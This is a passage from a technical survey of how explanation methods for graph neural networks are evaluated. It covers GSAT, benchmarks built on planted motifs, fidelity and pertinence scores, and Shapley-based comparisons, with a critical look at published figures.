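He, Mishne and colleagues also measured how often the condition in their proof holds. They used the GCN, GAT and GIN models mentioned earlier, trained on five node-classification and three graph-classification datasets. For each edge, they lowered the mask value from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and checked whether the gradient changed sign.

In node classification, only a small percentage of edges changed sign, and the percentage was slightly higher in more nonlinear networks. For one prediction by a two-layer GCN on Cora, GNNExplainer's mask had a similarity of 0.957 with the positive-gradient rule. In graph classification, almost all edges changed sign. The graph classifiers also used mean pooling and layer normalisation, so these operations, rather than the type of task, may explain the difference.

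The proof therefore has little bearing on graph classifiers, although GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the positive-gradient rule there. He, Mishne and colleagues suggest that the penalties lead GNNExplainer to discard some edges whose gradients are negative at weight 1 but positive at lower weights. This explanation of the experiment is plausible but does not follow from the theorem.

The theory from He, Mishne and colleagues mostly covers linear networks with two classes. It treats edges one at a time, so it cannot describe the redundant pair above, where the gradient of one edge depends on the mask value of the other. They leave explainers with shared parameters, such as PGExplainer, to future work. A shared network may be unable to give every edge the value that the edge's own gradient pushes it towards.

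### Attention trained as a mask

Learned explainers leave the original GNN unchanged, whereas graph stochastic attention (GSAT), introduced by Miao and colleagues, trains a GNN to make predictions through its own edge mask. The GNN first computes node vectors from the whole graph, and a small network turns the vectors at the ends of each edge into a probability $q$. Training then keeps each edge with probability $q$, and the same GNN predicts the label from the remaining graph. After training, these probabilities serve as edge scores.

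The loss adds a penalty to the usual classification loss, which for each edge is

$$q\,\big(\log q-\log r\big)+(1-q)\,\big(\log(1-q)-\log(1-r)\big),$$

with $r=0.7$ by default. The penalty is 0 at a probability of 0.7, about 0.36 at 1 and about 1.20 at 0. Edges that don't help the prediction therefore tend to stay near 0.7 and are absent from 30% of training passes. Edges that the model needs move towards 1, because losing them at random would cause errors. Unlike the size penalty in GNNExplainer, this penalty does not favour the smallest possible subgraph. A score of 0.7 is the default and does not mean that an edge is fairly important.

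GSAT avoids two problems of ordinary attention. Its edge probabilities at a node don't have to sum to 1, so an edge's score does not automatically fall when the node has more neighbours. It also gives each edge a single score, so there is no need to average over layers or heads.

The random removal appears essential. When Miao and colleagues used the probabilities as fixed weights instead, explanation quality fell more than in any of their other ablations. This is probably because a network can compensate for a small fixed weight by enlarging the message later, but cannot recover a missing message.

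The GraphMask paper found a similar difference in a GNN-based model that identifies the semantic roles of words in a sentence (who did what to whom). This model scales every message by an ordinary learned gate. Dropping the 42% of messages with the lowest gates reduced its F1 score by 16.1%. GraphMask removed at least 84% of the messages from two versions of this model, with a loss of less than 1%. The model's own gates therefore did not show which messages it could do without.

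On the mutagenic molecules, GSAT identified the known groups with an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.61 to 0.62 for the three learned explainers. But GSAT's scores describe a model that Miao and colleagues trained to produce them. Even when GSAT starts from an existing GNN, it changes the GNN's parameters, so its scores do not explain the original model.

Miao and colleagues also prove that the ideal objective behind GSAT selects the subgraph that determines the label. The proof assumes that, apart from independent noise, the label also determines the subgraph. This assumption fails if two different patterns lead to the same label, as when either of two chemical groups makes a molecule mutagenic.

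### Whether trained attention is faithful

A model that predicts from its own mask can still give a misleading explanation. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that self-explainable GNNs, a class that includes GSAT, can predict as well as possible while their explanations are unrelated to how they infer the labels.

This is possible because the part of the model that chooses the mask sees the whole graph. That part could predict the label itself, then keep one irrelevant edge for class A and another for class B. The second part would then only need to detect which edge was left. Azzolin and colleagues found that useless explanations can emerge unintentionally, and that an attacker can plant them to hide a model's use of sensitive attributes. Because existing faithfulness metrics can miss these cases, Azzolin and colleagues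 propose a new one.

A more ordinary explanation can also be faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another, as Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. Some metrics test sufficiency, by changing the rest of the graph and checking that the prediction stays the same. Others test necessity, by changing the explanation and checking that the prediction changes. If two edges are redundant, either edge alone is sufficient but neither is necessary. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks, explanations that show only a minimal pattern for the class have no faithfulness.

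Low scores from these models also deserve less trust than high ones. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes a check that runs a self-explainable GNN on its own masked graph and compares the new mask with the first. On datasets with known explanations, the scores of important edges stayed fairly stable, and most changes were on unimportant edges.

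A less drastic change to training can also help. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) added a penalty on the entropy of attention weights, which makes each agent concentrate its attention on fewer others. Attention weights from models trained this way gave the most faithful explanations in the study. Without the penalty, GNNExplainer's explanations were more faithful. GraphMask came last in both cases, which the paper attributes to its binary masks being unable to represent different degrees of influence.

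## Comparisons against planted motifs

A test with a known answer is appealing when metrics give conflicting results about whether an explanation is faithful. Ying and colleagues built one by inserting small patterns, called motifs, into synthetic graphs and labelling each node by its place in them. An explainer does well if it scores the motif's edges above the other edges. GRAD and ATT are known as weak baselines largely because of this test.

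### The datasets and the score

There are four datasets, each a single graph:

| Dataset | Base graph | Planted motif | Node features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Random graph with hubs, 300 nodes | 80 five-node "houses" | None | 4 |
| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs | Houses | Random, with a different distribution in each half | 8 |
| Tree-Cycles | Binary tree | Six-node cycles | None | 2 |
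| Tree-Grid | Binary tree | 3-by-3 grids | None | 2 |

"BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a random-graph model in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many neighbours. A house is a square with a triangle on top and has six edges. In BA-Shapes, the graph neural network predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside all houses. Each motif is attached to a random node of the base graph, and BA-Shapes also has extra random edges.

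Luo and colleagues treat the evaluation as edge classification, with motif edges as positives, all other edges as negatives, and the explainer's scores as predictions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counted as half. If two motif edges score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other edges score 0.5 and 0.1, the motif edge scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

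An explanation can have a high AUC and still have a poor list of top edges, because motif edges are rare. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) report in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that the computation graph of a BA-Shapes target has about 739 edges on average for a three-layer model. On a graph of that size, an AUC of 0.88 means that a motif edge ranks below about 86 edges outside the house motif on average.

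The choice of target nodes also matters. Wang and colleagues followed earlier papers in explaining every fifth node from 400 to 700. If the nodes are numbered house by house, these targets all occupy the same position in their houses, so the score covers only one of the three node roles.

### The published figures

The first three rows below come from Ying and colleagues, and the last from Luo and colleagues.

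| Method | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.905 | 0.667 |
| ATT | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.824 | 0.612 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 0.875 |
| PGExplainer | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.907 |

Luo and colleagues swap the two Tree-Grid baselines, giving 0.612 for GRAD and 0.667 for ATT. This looks like a copying error, because the original table gives 0.667 for GRAD, and so does *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021), which compares its own explainer with GRAD and GNNExplainer.

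The mix-up affects how one reads the best-known claim about GNNExplainer, that it beats the alternatives by up to 43.0%. That figure is the relative gain over ATT on Tree-Grid, $0.875/0.612-1$. The relative gain over GRAD is 31% on Tree-Grid, but only about 5%, or 0.043 in AUC, on each of BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. Ying and colleagues also report an average gain of 17.1%, which is the mean of the eight relative gains over both baselines on all four datasets. Against GRAD alone, the average is 13%.

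Ying and colleagues call their measure "explanation accuracy", while Luo and colleagues call the same numbers AUC. A reviewer of the second paper asked why the metric had changed and why only PGExplainer had standard deviations. The other methods probably lack them because their node-classification figures came from the earlier paper by Ying and colleagues. The figures match that paper's to three decimals apart from the swap, and Wang and colleagues also describe the GRAD figure for BA-Shapes as reused. PGExplainer's scores are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations between 0.007 and 0.019. The table therefore compares new runs with old figures, probably for differently trained models.

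Luo and colleagues also tested two graph-classification datasets. In BA-2motifs, each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle, and the motif determines the class. MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. An additional baseline, "Gradient", scores nodes by a gradient method and gives each edge the average score of the two nodes it connects.

| Method | BA-2motifs | MUTAG |
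|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.717 | 0.783 |
| ATT | 0.674 | 0.765 |
| Gradient | 0.773 | 0.653 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.742 | 0.727 |
| PGExplainer | 0.926 | 0.873 |

These results don't show that learned explainers generally outperform gradients. GRAD and ATT both did better than GNNExplainer on MUTAG, and the node-based gradient did better than it on BA-2motifs. PGExplainer's headline improvement of 24.7% is its gain over GNNExplainer on BA-2motifs. Its gain over Gradient, the strongest baseline on that dataset, is 20%.

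The two papers also disagree about the correct answer for MUTAG, and neither bases its answer on what the trained model used. Ying and colleagues praised GNNExplainer for finding the carbon rings as well as the NH₂ and NO₂ groups, and criticised the baselines for missing rings. Luo and colleagues observed that rings occur in both classes and so don't distinguish them. They counted only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups as correct and treated rings as errors.

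### How much the figures change when others run the test

*SEEN* (2021) tested gradient times input, a close relative of GRAD, on ten trained models per dataset, which gives an estimate of how much scores vary between models. The average AUCs, in the order of the first table, were 0.925, 0.614, 0.894 and 0.722. The BA-Shapes average equals GNNExplainer's published score, while the BA-Community average is far below GRAD's 0.750. On Tree-Grid the standard deviation was 0.143, and GNNExplainer's published lead over GRAD, 0.208, is only about one and a half times that.

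*Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020) ran the baselines on noisy versions of the four datasets. It reports accuracy (the share of all edges classified correctly) and recall (the share of motif edges found). Each cell below gives accuracy, then recall.

| Method | BA-Shapes (noisy) | BA-Community (noisy) | Tree-Cycles (noisy) | Tree-Grid (noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.979 / 0.275 | 0.985 / 0.201 | 0.802 / 0.377 | 0.746 / 0.359 |
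| GAT attention | 0.978 / 0.250 | 0.974 / 0.258 | 0.811 / 0.571 | 0.677 / 0.299 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.971 / 0.217 | 0.986 / 0.322 | 0.759 / 0.446 | 0.728 / 0.369 |

GRAD has higher accuracy than GNNExplainer on three datasets and lower recall on three, so the choice of metric reverses the overall result. Accuracy is not very informative on the first two datasets, because a method that selected no edges would probably also score close to 1. Every method missed more than two-thirds of the motif edges on those datasets. Attention found the most motif edges on Tree-Cycles, although ATT came last on that dataset in the original table.

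PGExplainer's results have been hard to repeat. Yuan and colleagues ran several methods on BA-Shapes and BA-Community and, like an earlier reproducibility study, found PGExplainer's results less promising than those originally reported. GNN-LRP did best on BA-Shapes and GNNExplainer did best on BA-Community. Yuan and colleagues judged both methods competitive with GNN-GI, which scores walks with plain derivatives.

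Some of this variation probably comes from tuning. Luo and colleagues varied the weights of PGExplainer's size and entropy penalties. On BA-Shapes the AUC hardly moved, and the scale of their plot runs only from 0.96 to 0.97. On BA-Community the scale runs from 0.4 to 1, and the entropy penalty was important for a good result. When they tuned the settings on validation data, some scores rose above those in the main table. Real data has no planted motifs to tune against. A gradient has no such settings, although the steps applied to it afterwards can matter just as much.

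Wang and colleagues could not load the published models in newer versions of the software, so they trained a new one. GNNExplainer's AUC on BA-Shapes also rose, from the published 92.5% to 99% with the new model. That increase is larger than GNNExplainer's original lead over GRAD on this dataset.

ATT's low score may partly come from averaging the attention weights. Shin and colleagues compared GATT with seven other explainers, including the gradient, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. GATT ranked second or third on BA-Shapes, with an AUC above 0.95. ATT's published score on BA-Shapes is 0.815, although for a different model.

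### A sigmoid that changes the ranking

Wang and colleagues also examined how the released GNNExplainer code turns gradients into scores. It takes the absolute value of the loss gradient and applies a sigmoid,

$$s(x;T)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/T}},$$

with the temperature $T$ set to 1. The purpose is to obtain numbers that look like probabilities. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and a sigmoid preserves order, so in exact arithmetic this step would have no effect.

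However, rounding can turn very small gradients into ties. Suppose a binary classifier predicts the correct class with a logit of 18. The loss gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by $1-p$, which is about $1.5\times10^{-8}$. Two edges with logit gradients of 1 and 0.1 have loss gradients of about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ and $1.5\times10^{-9}$ in absolute value. The sigmoid should give 0.5000000038 and 0.5000000004, but single-precision arithmetic stores both as exactly 0.5, so the edges tie in the ranking even though the first gradient is ten times as large as the second.

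A very low temperature causes the opposite problem, since it turns every nonzero gradient into 1. If gradients below a threshold are first set to zero, each edge gets one of two scores. The AUC is then excellent if the threshold happens to separate the motif from the other edges, and poor otherwise. By changing the threshold and the temperature, Wang and colleagues could move the gradient's AUC on BA-Shapes anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0 with the same model and gradients.

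For their own comparison, they set gradients below 0.001 to zero and averaged the AUC over temperatures from $10^{-18}$ to $10^5$. They say that this mapping is not robust and should be replaced. It would be simpler to compute the AUC directly from the absolute gradients, since the AUC requires only a ranking, not probabilities. The sigmoid lowered the published score of 0.882 by an unknown amount, so that score reflects the particular implementation as much as the gradient.

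### What the ATT baseline explained

The ATT figures have a different problem because they describe a separately trained attention model. A low AUC could mean that attention weights explain that model poorly, that the model relied on evidence other than the motif, or that it learned the task less well. Comparing the weights with the planted motif cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

In their main text, Luo and colleagues describe training another model with attention layers for ATT, but their supplement describes one GNN shared by ATT, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. The architecture listed in the supplement has ordinary GNN layers and no attention, so the main text is more likely to be right.

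It is also unclear what kind of attention the baseline used. Ying and colleagues state in the README for their code that they provide a graph attention model, but they do not describe there how it computes the weights. Three of the datasets have no node features, and Wang and colleagues describe the features of BA-Shapes as constant. As shown earlier, a standard GAT with constant features gives equal weight to all inputs and cannot learn these labels.

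If attention were uniform, a node with $d$ neighbours and a self-loop would give each input a weight of $1/(d+1)$. Most house nodes have two or three neighbours, so edges into them would have weights of 1/3 or 1/4. The published edge counts imply that base-graph nodes in BA-Shapes have about ten neighbours on average, and few have fewer than five, so edges into them would mostly have weights of 1/6 or lower. ATT would therefore rank nearly every house edge above nearly every other edge, and its AUC would be close to 1.

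A model that has learned nothing could get an almost perfect score on BA-Shapes simply because its attention weights reflect the number of neighbours. The published score is lower, at 0.815, so the baseline probably did not combine a standard GAT with constant features, and either the nodes had some other input or the layer computed attention differently.

The same calculation gives a less favourable result on Tree-Grid. An edge at the centre of the grid joins a node with three neighbours to one with four, so its average weight over the two directions is about 0.23. An ordinary edge inside the tree joins two nodes with three neighbours each and gets 0.25. Neighbour counts therefore don't help identify the edges in the middle of the grid, which may be one reason the published scores are lowest on Tree-Grid.

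### Finding the motif without the model

Another shortcut is to rank edges by their distance from the target and ignore the model. Suppose the target is a middle node of a house and is also connected to a base-graph node with ten other neighbours. Three house edges touch the target, and the other three touch one of its neighbours. Outside the house, only the connecting edge touches the target, and ten more edges touch the base-graph node. If there are 300 edges outside the house within reach, this ranking has an AUC of 0.99, higher than any score in the first table.

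Edge gradients also give higher scores to edges near the target, as shown earlier, so a good AUC on BA-Shapes is weak evidence that they reflect what the model learned. A published AUC would be more informative if it were reported with the AUC from ranking edges only by their distance to the target.

*Perturb More, Trap More* (2020) selects as many top-ranked nodes as the motif contains and counts how many are correct. Random scores did reasonably well by this measure on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, because a target's neighbourhood there contains few nodes outside the motif. The AUC corrects for this, since random scores average 0.5 in a neighbourhood of any size, but not for distance or degree. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also warns that trivial baselines, such as a random node or edge, can recover the correct explanations in some existing benchmarks. It tested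 eight explainers and found that they fail on graphs where the correct explanation is large.

### When the model does not use the motif

A planted motif determines the label, but the model may predict the label another way. A tutorial by Khan and Mobaraki (2023) lists redundant evidence, bias, weak models and misaligned architectures among the challenges for explaining GNNs. Each can make a faithful explanation look wrong when it is compared with the motif.

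*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* showed that BA-Shapes contains redundant evidence. The house motif led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did a square or a triangle. If a model uses only the triangle, a perfect explainer gives the triangle's three edges a score of 1 and all other edges 0. The other three house edges then tie with the edges outside the house, so the AUC measured against the whole house is 0.75. An explainer that highlighted the entire house would get an AUC of 1, although the model did not use half of those edges.

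To fix this, the paper searches for the smallest motif from which the particular GNN makes a confident prediction, and uses that motif as the correct answer. This is an improvement because the answer now depends on the model. But a model may use more evidence than this minimum, as in the earlier colour-counting task, and the comparison then favours methods such as GNNExplainer over methods that report everything the model used.

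Bias matters when the model can predict a class by default. In BA-2motifs, for example, a model could detect only houses and assign every graph without one to the cycle class. It would classify all graphs correctly without detecting a cycle, but the benchmark's correct explanation for a graph in the cycle class would still be the cycle's edges.

An architecture is misaligned with the task if it cannot use the planted evidence. A mild case is a three-layer model making a prediction for a corner node of a 3-by-3 grid. The opposite corner is four steps away, so the two edges there lie outside the computation tree and cannot affect the prediction. A faithful explainer gives both edges a score of zero, although they belong to the motif. Whether this lowers the AUC depends on whether the evaluation includes edges the model cannot reach.

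Weak models are the easiest problem to test for, because one can evaluate explanations while a model is still learning. Wang and colleagues did this on BA-Shapes, using copies of the model saved at several points during training. The AUC of the gradient methods rose with the model's accuracy, as one would hope if the model relies more on the motif as it learns. PGExplainer and a version of GNNExplainer with continuous masks had high AUCs even early in training, when the model was still inaccurate.

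I think this is the most damaging result for the standard comparison. If an explainer finds the house when the model cannot yet recognise houses, it is not describing the model. PGExplainer may find houses this way because its input includes the GNN's node vectors, and even an untrained GNN can give house nodes different vectors from hubs. Its score would then measure how easily a small network can pick out houses, rather than how well it explains the GNN. Gradients depend more on training, which is a point in their favour, but an AUC measured only on a fully trained model cannot show this.

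Luo and colleagues report that their models classified 93% to 99% of the test nodes correctly on the four datasets, so weak models are unlikely to explain the published scores. But high accuracy doesn't rule out the other problems, because a model that uses only triangles or a default class can be just as accurate.

### Tests where the motif is harder to avoid

Shin and colleagues also used a benchmark that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer introduced in 2021. A few nodes of a random graph are infected, and the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. This is a better task because information about the infection has to travel along that path, so the model cannot use a triangle or a count of neighbours instead. GATT did better on this task than the seven other explainers. Attention can therefore locate a planted explanation well if one follows the weights along the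 routes to the target.

There is also evidence that planted motifs are a reasonable guide to how methods rank. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared motif-based scores with scores that need no known answer and instead measure whether an explanation is necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction. The two kinds of score had a high positive rank correlation on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. This agreement would be surprising if the models had mostly ignored the motifs.

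The correlation is better support for conclusions about large differences than small ones. A method that misses most of the house motif will probably score badly by either standard. GRAD's deficit of 0.043 on BA-Shapes is harder to trust, because retraining the model changed GNNExplainer's score by more than that, and changing a temperature and a threshold changed GRAD's score by ten times as much.

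## Comparisons by deleting edges

Real graphs rarely come with a planted motif, so researchers test explainers' scores against the model's output instead. They delete the edges that an explainer ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes, or keep only those edges and measure how much of the prediction remains. A third test deletes the highest-ranked edges throughout a dataset and retrains the model on what is left. In several tests of the first two kinds, gradients do better than their reputation from BA-Shapes suggests, although the result depends on how researchers turn gradients into a ranking and what they count as a deletion.

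### The two fidelity scores

Let $S$ be the edges in an explanation and $\Phi$ the probability of the class that the model predicts on the full graph $G$. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+=\Phi(G)-\Phi(G\setminus S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-=\Phi(G)-\Phi(S),$$

where $\Phi(S)$ is the output when only the edges in $S$ remain. Suppose the probability is 0.9 on the full graph, 0.4 without the explanation's edges and 0.85 with only those edges. Then $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 0.5 and $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is 0.05. A high $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ means that the model needs the edges, and a $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ near zero means that they are enough. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, call the first score comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency.

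An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. In the earlier example of a redundant pair, either edge is enough for the prediction. An explanation that contains only one of the edges therefore scores 0 on both, which is the best result for sufficiency and the worst for necessity. If the model needs both edges, the same explanation scores 1 on both.

An explanation that contains every edge always has a $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ of zero, so a fair comparison has to fix the explanation's size. *GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) deletes the ten highest-ranked edges for $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and the lowest-ranked 30% for $\mathrm{Fid}_-$. Longa and colleagues instead average the scores over about 100 thresholds.

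Definitions also differ in how they treat the sign of the change in output. Akkas takes the absolute value of each difference, so a deletion that raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 counts as much as one that lowers it to 0.3. Ignoring the sign lowers an explainer's score less under this definition than under one that counts only drops. It can still lower the score, because deleting a supporting edge and an opposing edge together may leave the output unchanged.

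### A benchmark of eight explainers

In *Measuring What Matters* (July 2026), Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues compared eight explainers on ten tasks. They defined one node task and one edge task on each of five datasets, including Cora, BA-Shapes and a network of GitHub developers. They trained two-layer GCN and GAT models and applied every explainer to the same 100 predictions per task.

Their faithfulness measure, pertinence, compares an explainer's ranking with random rankings. The procedure deletes edges one at a time in the explainer's order until the predicted class changes, or, in regression, until the output passes a threshold. It stops after 100 deletions at the latest. If this takes $K$ deletions, the score against one random order is

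$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[C_{\mathrm{exp}}(k)<C_{\mathrm{rand}}(k)\big],$$

where $C(k)$ is the model's output after $k$ deletions. Each term is 1 if the explainer's order has lowered the output further than the random order has, and 0 otherwise. The final score averages over 30 to 100 random orders.

Suppose four neighbours add 3, 1, 1 and −1 to a logit under sum aggregation, and the class changes when the logit reaches 0. Deleting edges in order of their signed gradients lowers the logit from 4 to 1 and then to 0. A random order might delete an edge that adds 1 and then the edge that adds 3, which lowers the logit to 3 and then to 0. The explainer's order gives a lower logit after the first deletion and the same logit after the second, so it scores only 0.5 against this random order, even though no ranking is better.

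Ties count as failures, so a random ranking scores 0.5 only if there are no ties. If 14% of the comparisons were ties, it would score about 0.43. Nerini and colleagues therefore warn that a ranking that scores below 0.5 is not necessarily worse than random.

The average edge pertinence for each kind of task was as follows:

| Method | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
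|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input times gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

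Guided backpropagation and deconvolution are variants of the gradient that treat ReLU units differently in the backward pass. The top four methods all beat both learned explainers by a wide margin on every kind of task. The plain signed gradient does almost as well as integrated gradients.

### The cost of losing the sign

Saliency gets much lower scores than input times gradient, although both start from the same derivative. Nerini and colleagues built their library on PyTorch Geometric, where input times gradient is the signed gradient and saliency takes absolute values by default, as described earlier. The paper does not state whether their saliency takes absolute values, but it probably does, because otherwise the two methods would have produced the same rankings and practically the same scores.

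If this reading is right, losing the sign accounts for the gap, which is 0.18 in node classification and 0.43 in node regression. In the example above, taking absolute values gives the edge carrying −1 the same score as the edges carrying 1. If that edge is deleted second, the logit rises from 1 to 2 instead of falling to 0.

The gap may be larger in regression because there is no predicted class for edges to support, as most edges may do in classification, and many edges may lower the output. Taking absolute values then ranks a large share of these edges near the top. The results for guided backpropagation and deconvolution are consistent with this explanation, since they match those for input times gradient almost exactly in regression. The regression models use LeakyReLU units, so methods that change the gradient only at ReLU units would return the ordinary signed gradient.

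### Why the learned explainers did badly

Nerini and colleagues say that GNNExplainer and GraphMask gave weak results because they lack access to the model's internals and must rely on random perturbations. This can't be the whole explanation, because both methods train their masks by gradient descent through the model.

A more likely reason is that they optimise something other than deletion order. As shown earlier, GNNExplainer's masks tend to follow the sign of the gradient but lose much of its size. Pertinence depends heavily on which edges come first. GraphMask's gates can be exactly 0 or 1, so many edges may tie and be ordered arbitrarily.

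For regression, the test also measures something that GNNExplainer does not optimize for. A mask that reproduces a predicted value has to keep the edges that lower the value as well as those that raise it, but pertinence rewards only deletions that lower the output. This gives a signed method an advantage that has little to do with faithfulness.

The gap narrows if we count the deletions needed to change the prediction. In node classification, this number averaged 37 for integrated gradients, 38 for input times gradient, 42 for saliency, 43 for GNNExplainer and 61 for GraphMask, with standard deviations all above 20. A ranking can therefore beat random orders on most steps without giving a much shorter explanation. The benchmark does not include the number of deletions a random order would need. GNNExplainer scored 0.90 for node features in node classification, close to the 0.94 of the best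 methods, so its weakness in this task is confined to edges.

Nerini and colleagues tested only methods that had an explicit open-source licence, supported all four kinds of task, scored both features and edges, and handled edge features. These conditions excluded three important methods, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP. The researchers also did not test attention weights, even though half of the architectures were GATs. Their library is proprietary, so anyone repeating the study has to rebuild the library from the published pseudocode.

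### Shapley sampling

Akkas compared learned explainers and a gradient with a Shapley value method, which measures deletions directly. An edge's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that edge is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the edges to a graph that starts with none. In the redundant pair, whichever edge is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each edge has a Shapley value of 0.5, although their gradients and single removal effects were all zero.

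Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of edges. GNNShap instead samples 10,000 to 50,000 subsets for each target, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, using the coefficients as edge scores. It samples subsets of all sizes, while earlier Shapley-based methods concentrated on very small and very large ones.

The gradient baseline in this study differentiates with respect to node features rather than edges, sums the derivatives for each node, and gives each edge the average score of its two endpoints. An edge between two important nodes therefore ranks highly even if the edge itself contributes little to the prediction. The results below are for two-layer GCNs on Reddit (115 million edges) and ogbn-products (124 million edges). Higher $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and lower $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ are better.

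| Method | Reddit, $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | Reddit, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ | ogbn-products, $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | ogbn-products, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency on node features | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.061 |
| PGExplainer | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.082 |
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.159 | 0.021 |

On both Reddit and ogbn-products, saliency was better than either learned explainer at finding edges whose deletion damages the prediction. At finding edges that are sufficient for the prediction, it was worse than both on Reddit and better than both on ogbn-products. GNNShap beat all three methods on every measure. On six smaller networks, saliency always beat GNNExplainer on both scores, and it beat PGExplainer on all but one, a network of computer-science co-authors.

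The absolute numbers are small partly because the targets have many edges. On Reddit, a target's sampled neighbourhood had 7,238 edges on average, so deleting ten leaves nearly all of the input in place. The $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ test keeps 70% of the edges, far more than the small subgraph that GNNExplainer tries to find, so its results are weak evidence of whether a short explanation would be enough.

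GNNShap's lead is also less surprising given that it computes its scores from thousands of runs of the model on graphs with missing edges, which is the same operation a deletion test performs. If the test deletes only one edge, a ranking by measured removal effects gets the best possible score by definition. An edge gradient estimates removal effects from a single run on the intact graph. The comparison therefore measures how well each method approximates removal effects. That is a fair standard for anyone who wants to know what deletion would do, but it is not a neutral test of sensitivity or contribution.

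### Whether the rankings beat random edges

Akkas did not include a random ranking of edges, so his figures cannot show whether the weaker methods do better than chance. For example, a random ranking might score at least as high as GNNExplainer's $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ of 0.003 on Reddit.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* included random edges as a baseline. It kept the top 25% of each explanation and measured how much the class probabilities changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. On a synthetic graph with planted house-shaped subgraphs, random edges scored 0.419, GNNExplainer 0.302 and PGExplainer 0.171, so both learned explainers did better than random. SubgraphX, which searches for connected subgraphs, did worse than random at 0.548.

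These figures rank the methods in almost the reverse order of their overlap with the planted motif. PGExplainer's edges overlapped with it slightly less than random edges did (0.117 against 0.135), and SubgraphX's overlapped most (0.271). So the agreement between motif-based and deletion-based rankings in the previous section evidently does not hold everywhere. PGExplainer's low score also calls for some caution, because slightly perturbing the graph changed its masks completely. The average cosine distance between the old and new masks was 1.000, the value for two unrelated vectors.

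The same study tested gradients only on nodes and features. When it kept the top nodes, the plain gradient scored 0.392, against 0.579 for random nodes (lower is better). GNNExplainer's node scores did only slightly better than random, at 0.534. On two of three molecule datasets, the gradient's score was about half the random score. On the third, MUTAG, it was no better than random (0.598 against 0.590). Integrated gradients beat random nodes on all three. These results are indirect evidence about edges, since a node can be important for its own features.

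Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers, including plain and integrated edge gradients, on eight architectures, but did not include a random ranking for comparison. In graph classification, the model and explainer pair with the best fidelity used integrated edge gradients, while SubgraphX did best on average across architectures. Before testing, they turned each edge ranking into a node ranking by averaging the scores of the edges at each node. A node with one crucial edge and nine irrelevant ones then scores lower than a node with two moderately useful edges.

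Their study also shows why attention is hard to include in such comparisons. They discarded models with less than 95% training accuracy, and GAT fell below that threshold on all three graph-classification datasets without node features. This is expected from the earlier argument about identical features. On the fourth dataset, whose nodes have colours, GAT reached 99%.

Two other benchmarks add less on this question. Nerini and colleagues cite GraphFramEx (2022), which scores explainers by fidelity on real graphs, among the studies whose results agree with their finding for gradients. They describe GNNX-Bench (2024) as a study of the stability of perturbation-based explainers, so it does not compare those explainers with gradients.

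Beating random deletion by a clear margin can be easy. In Akkas's sample from Cora, a target had 159 edges in its computation tree on average, so a random choice of ten includes any given edge only about 6% of the time. A ranking by distance would delete the edges into the target first and soon cut it off from the graph, but none of these studies tests such a ranking. The gradient's pertinence of 0.87 shows that it finds edges whose deletion matters, but some of this success may come from the shape of the graph, as it did on BA-Shapes.

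### Graphs unlike the training data

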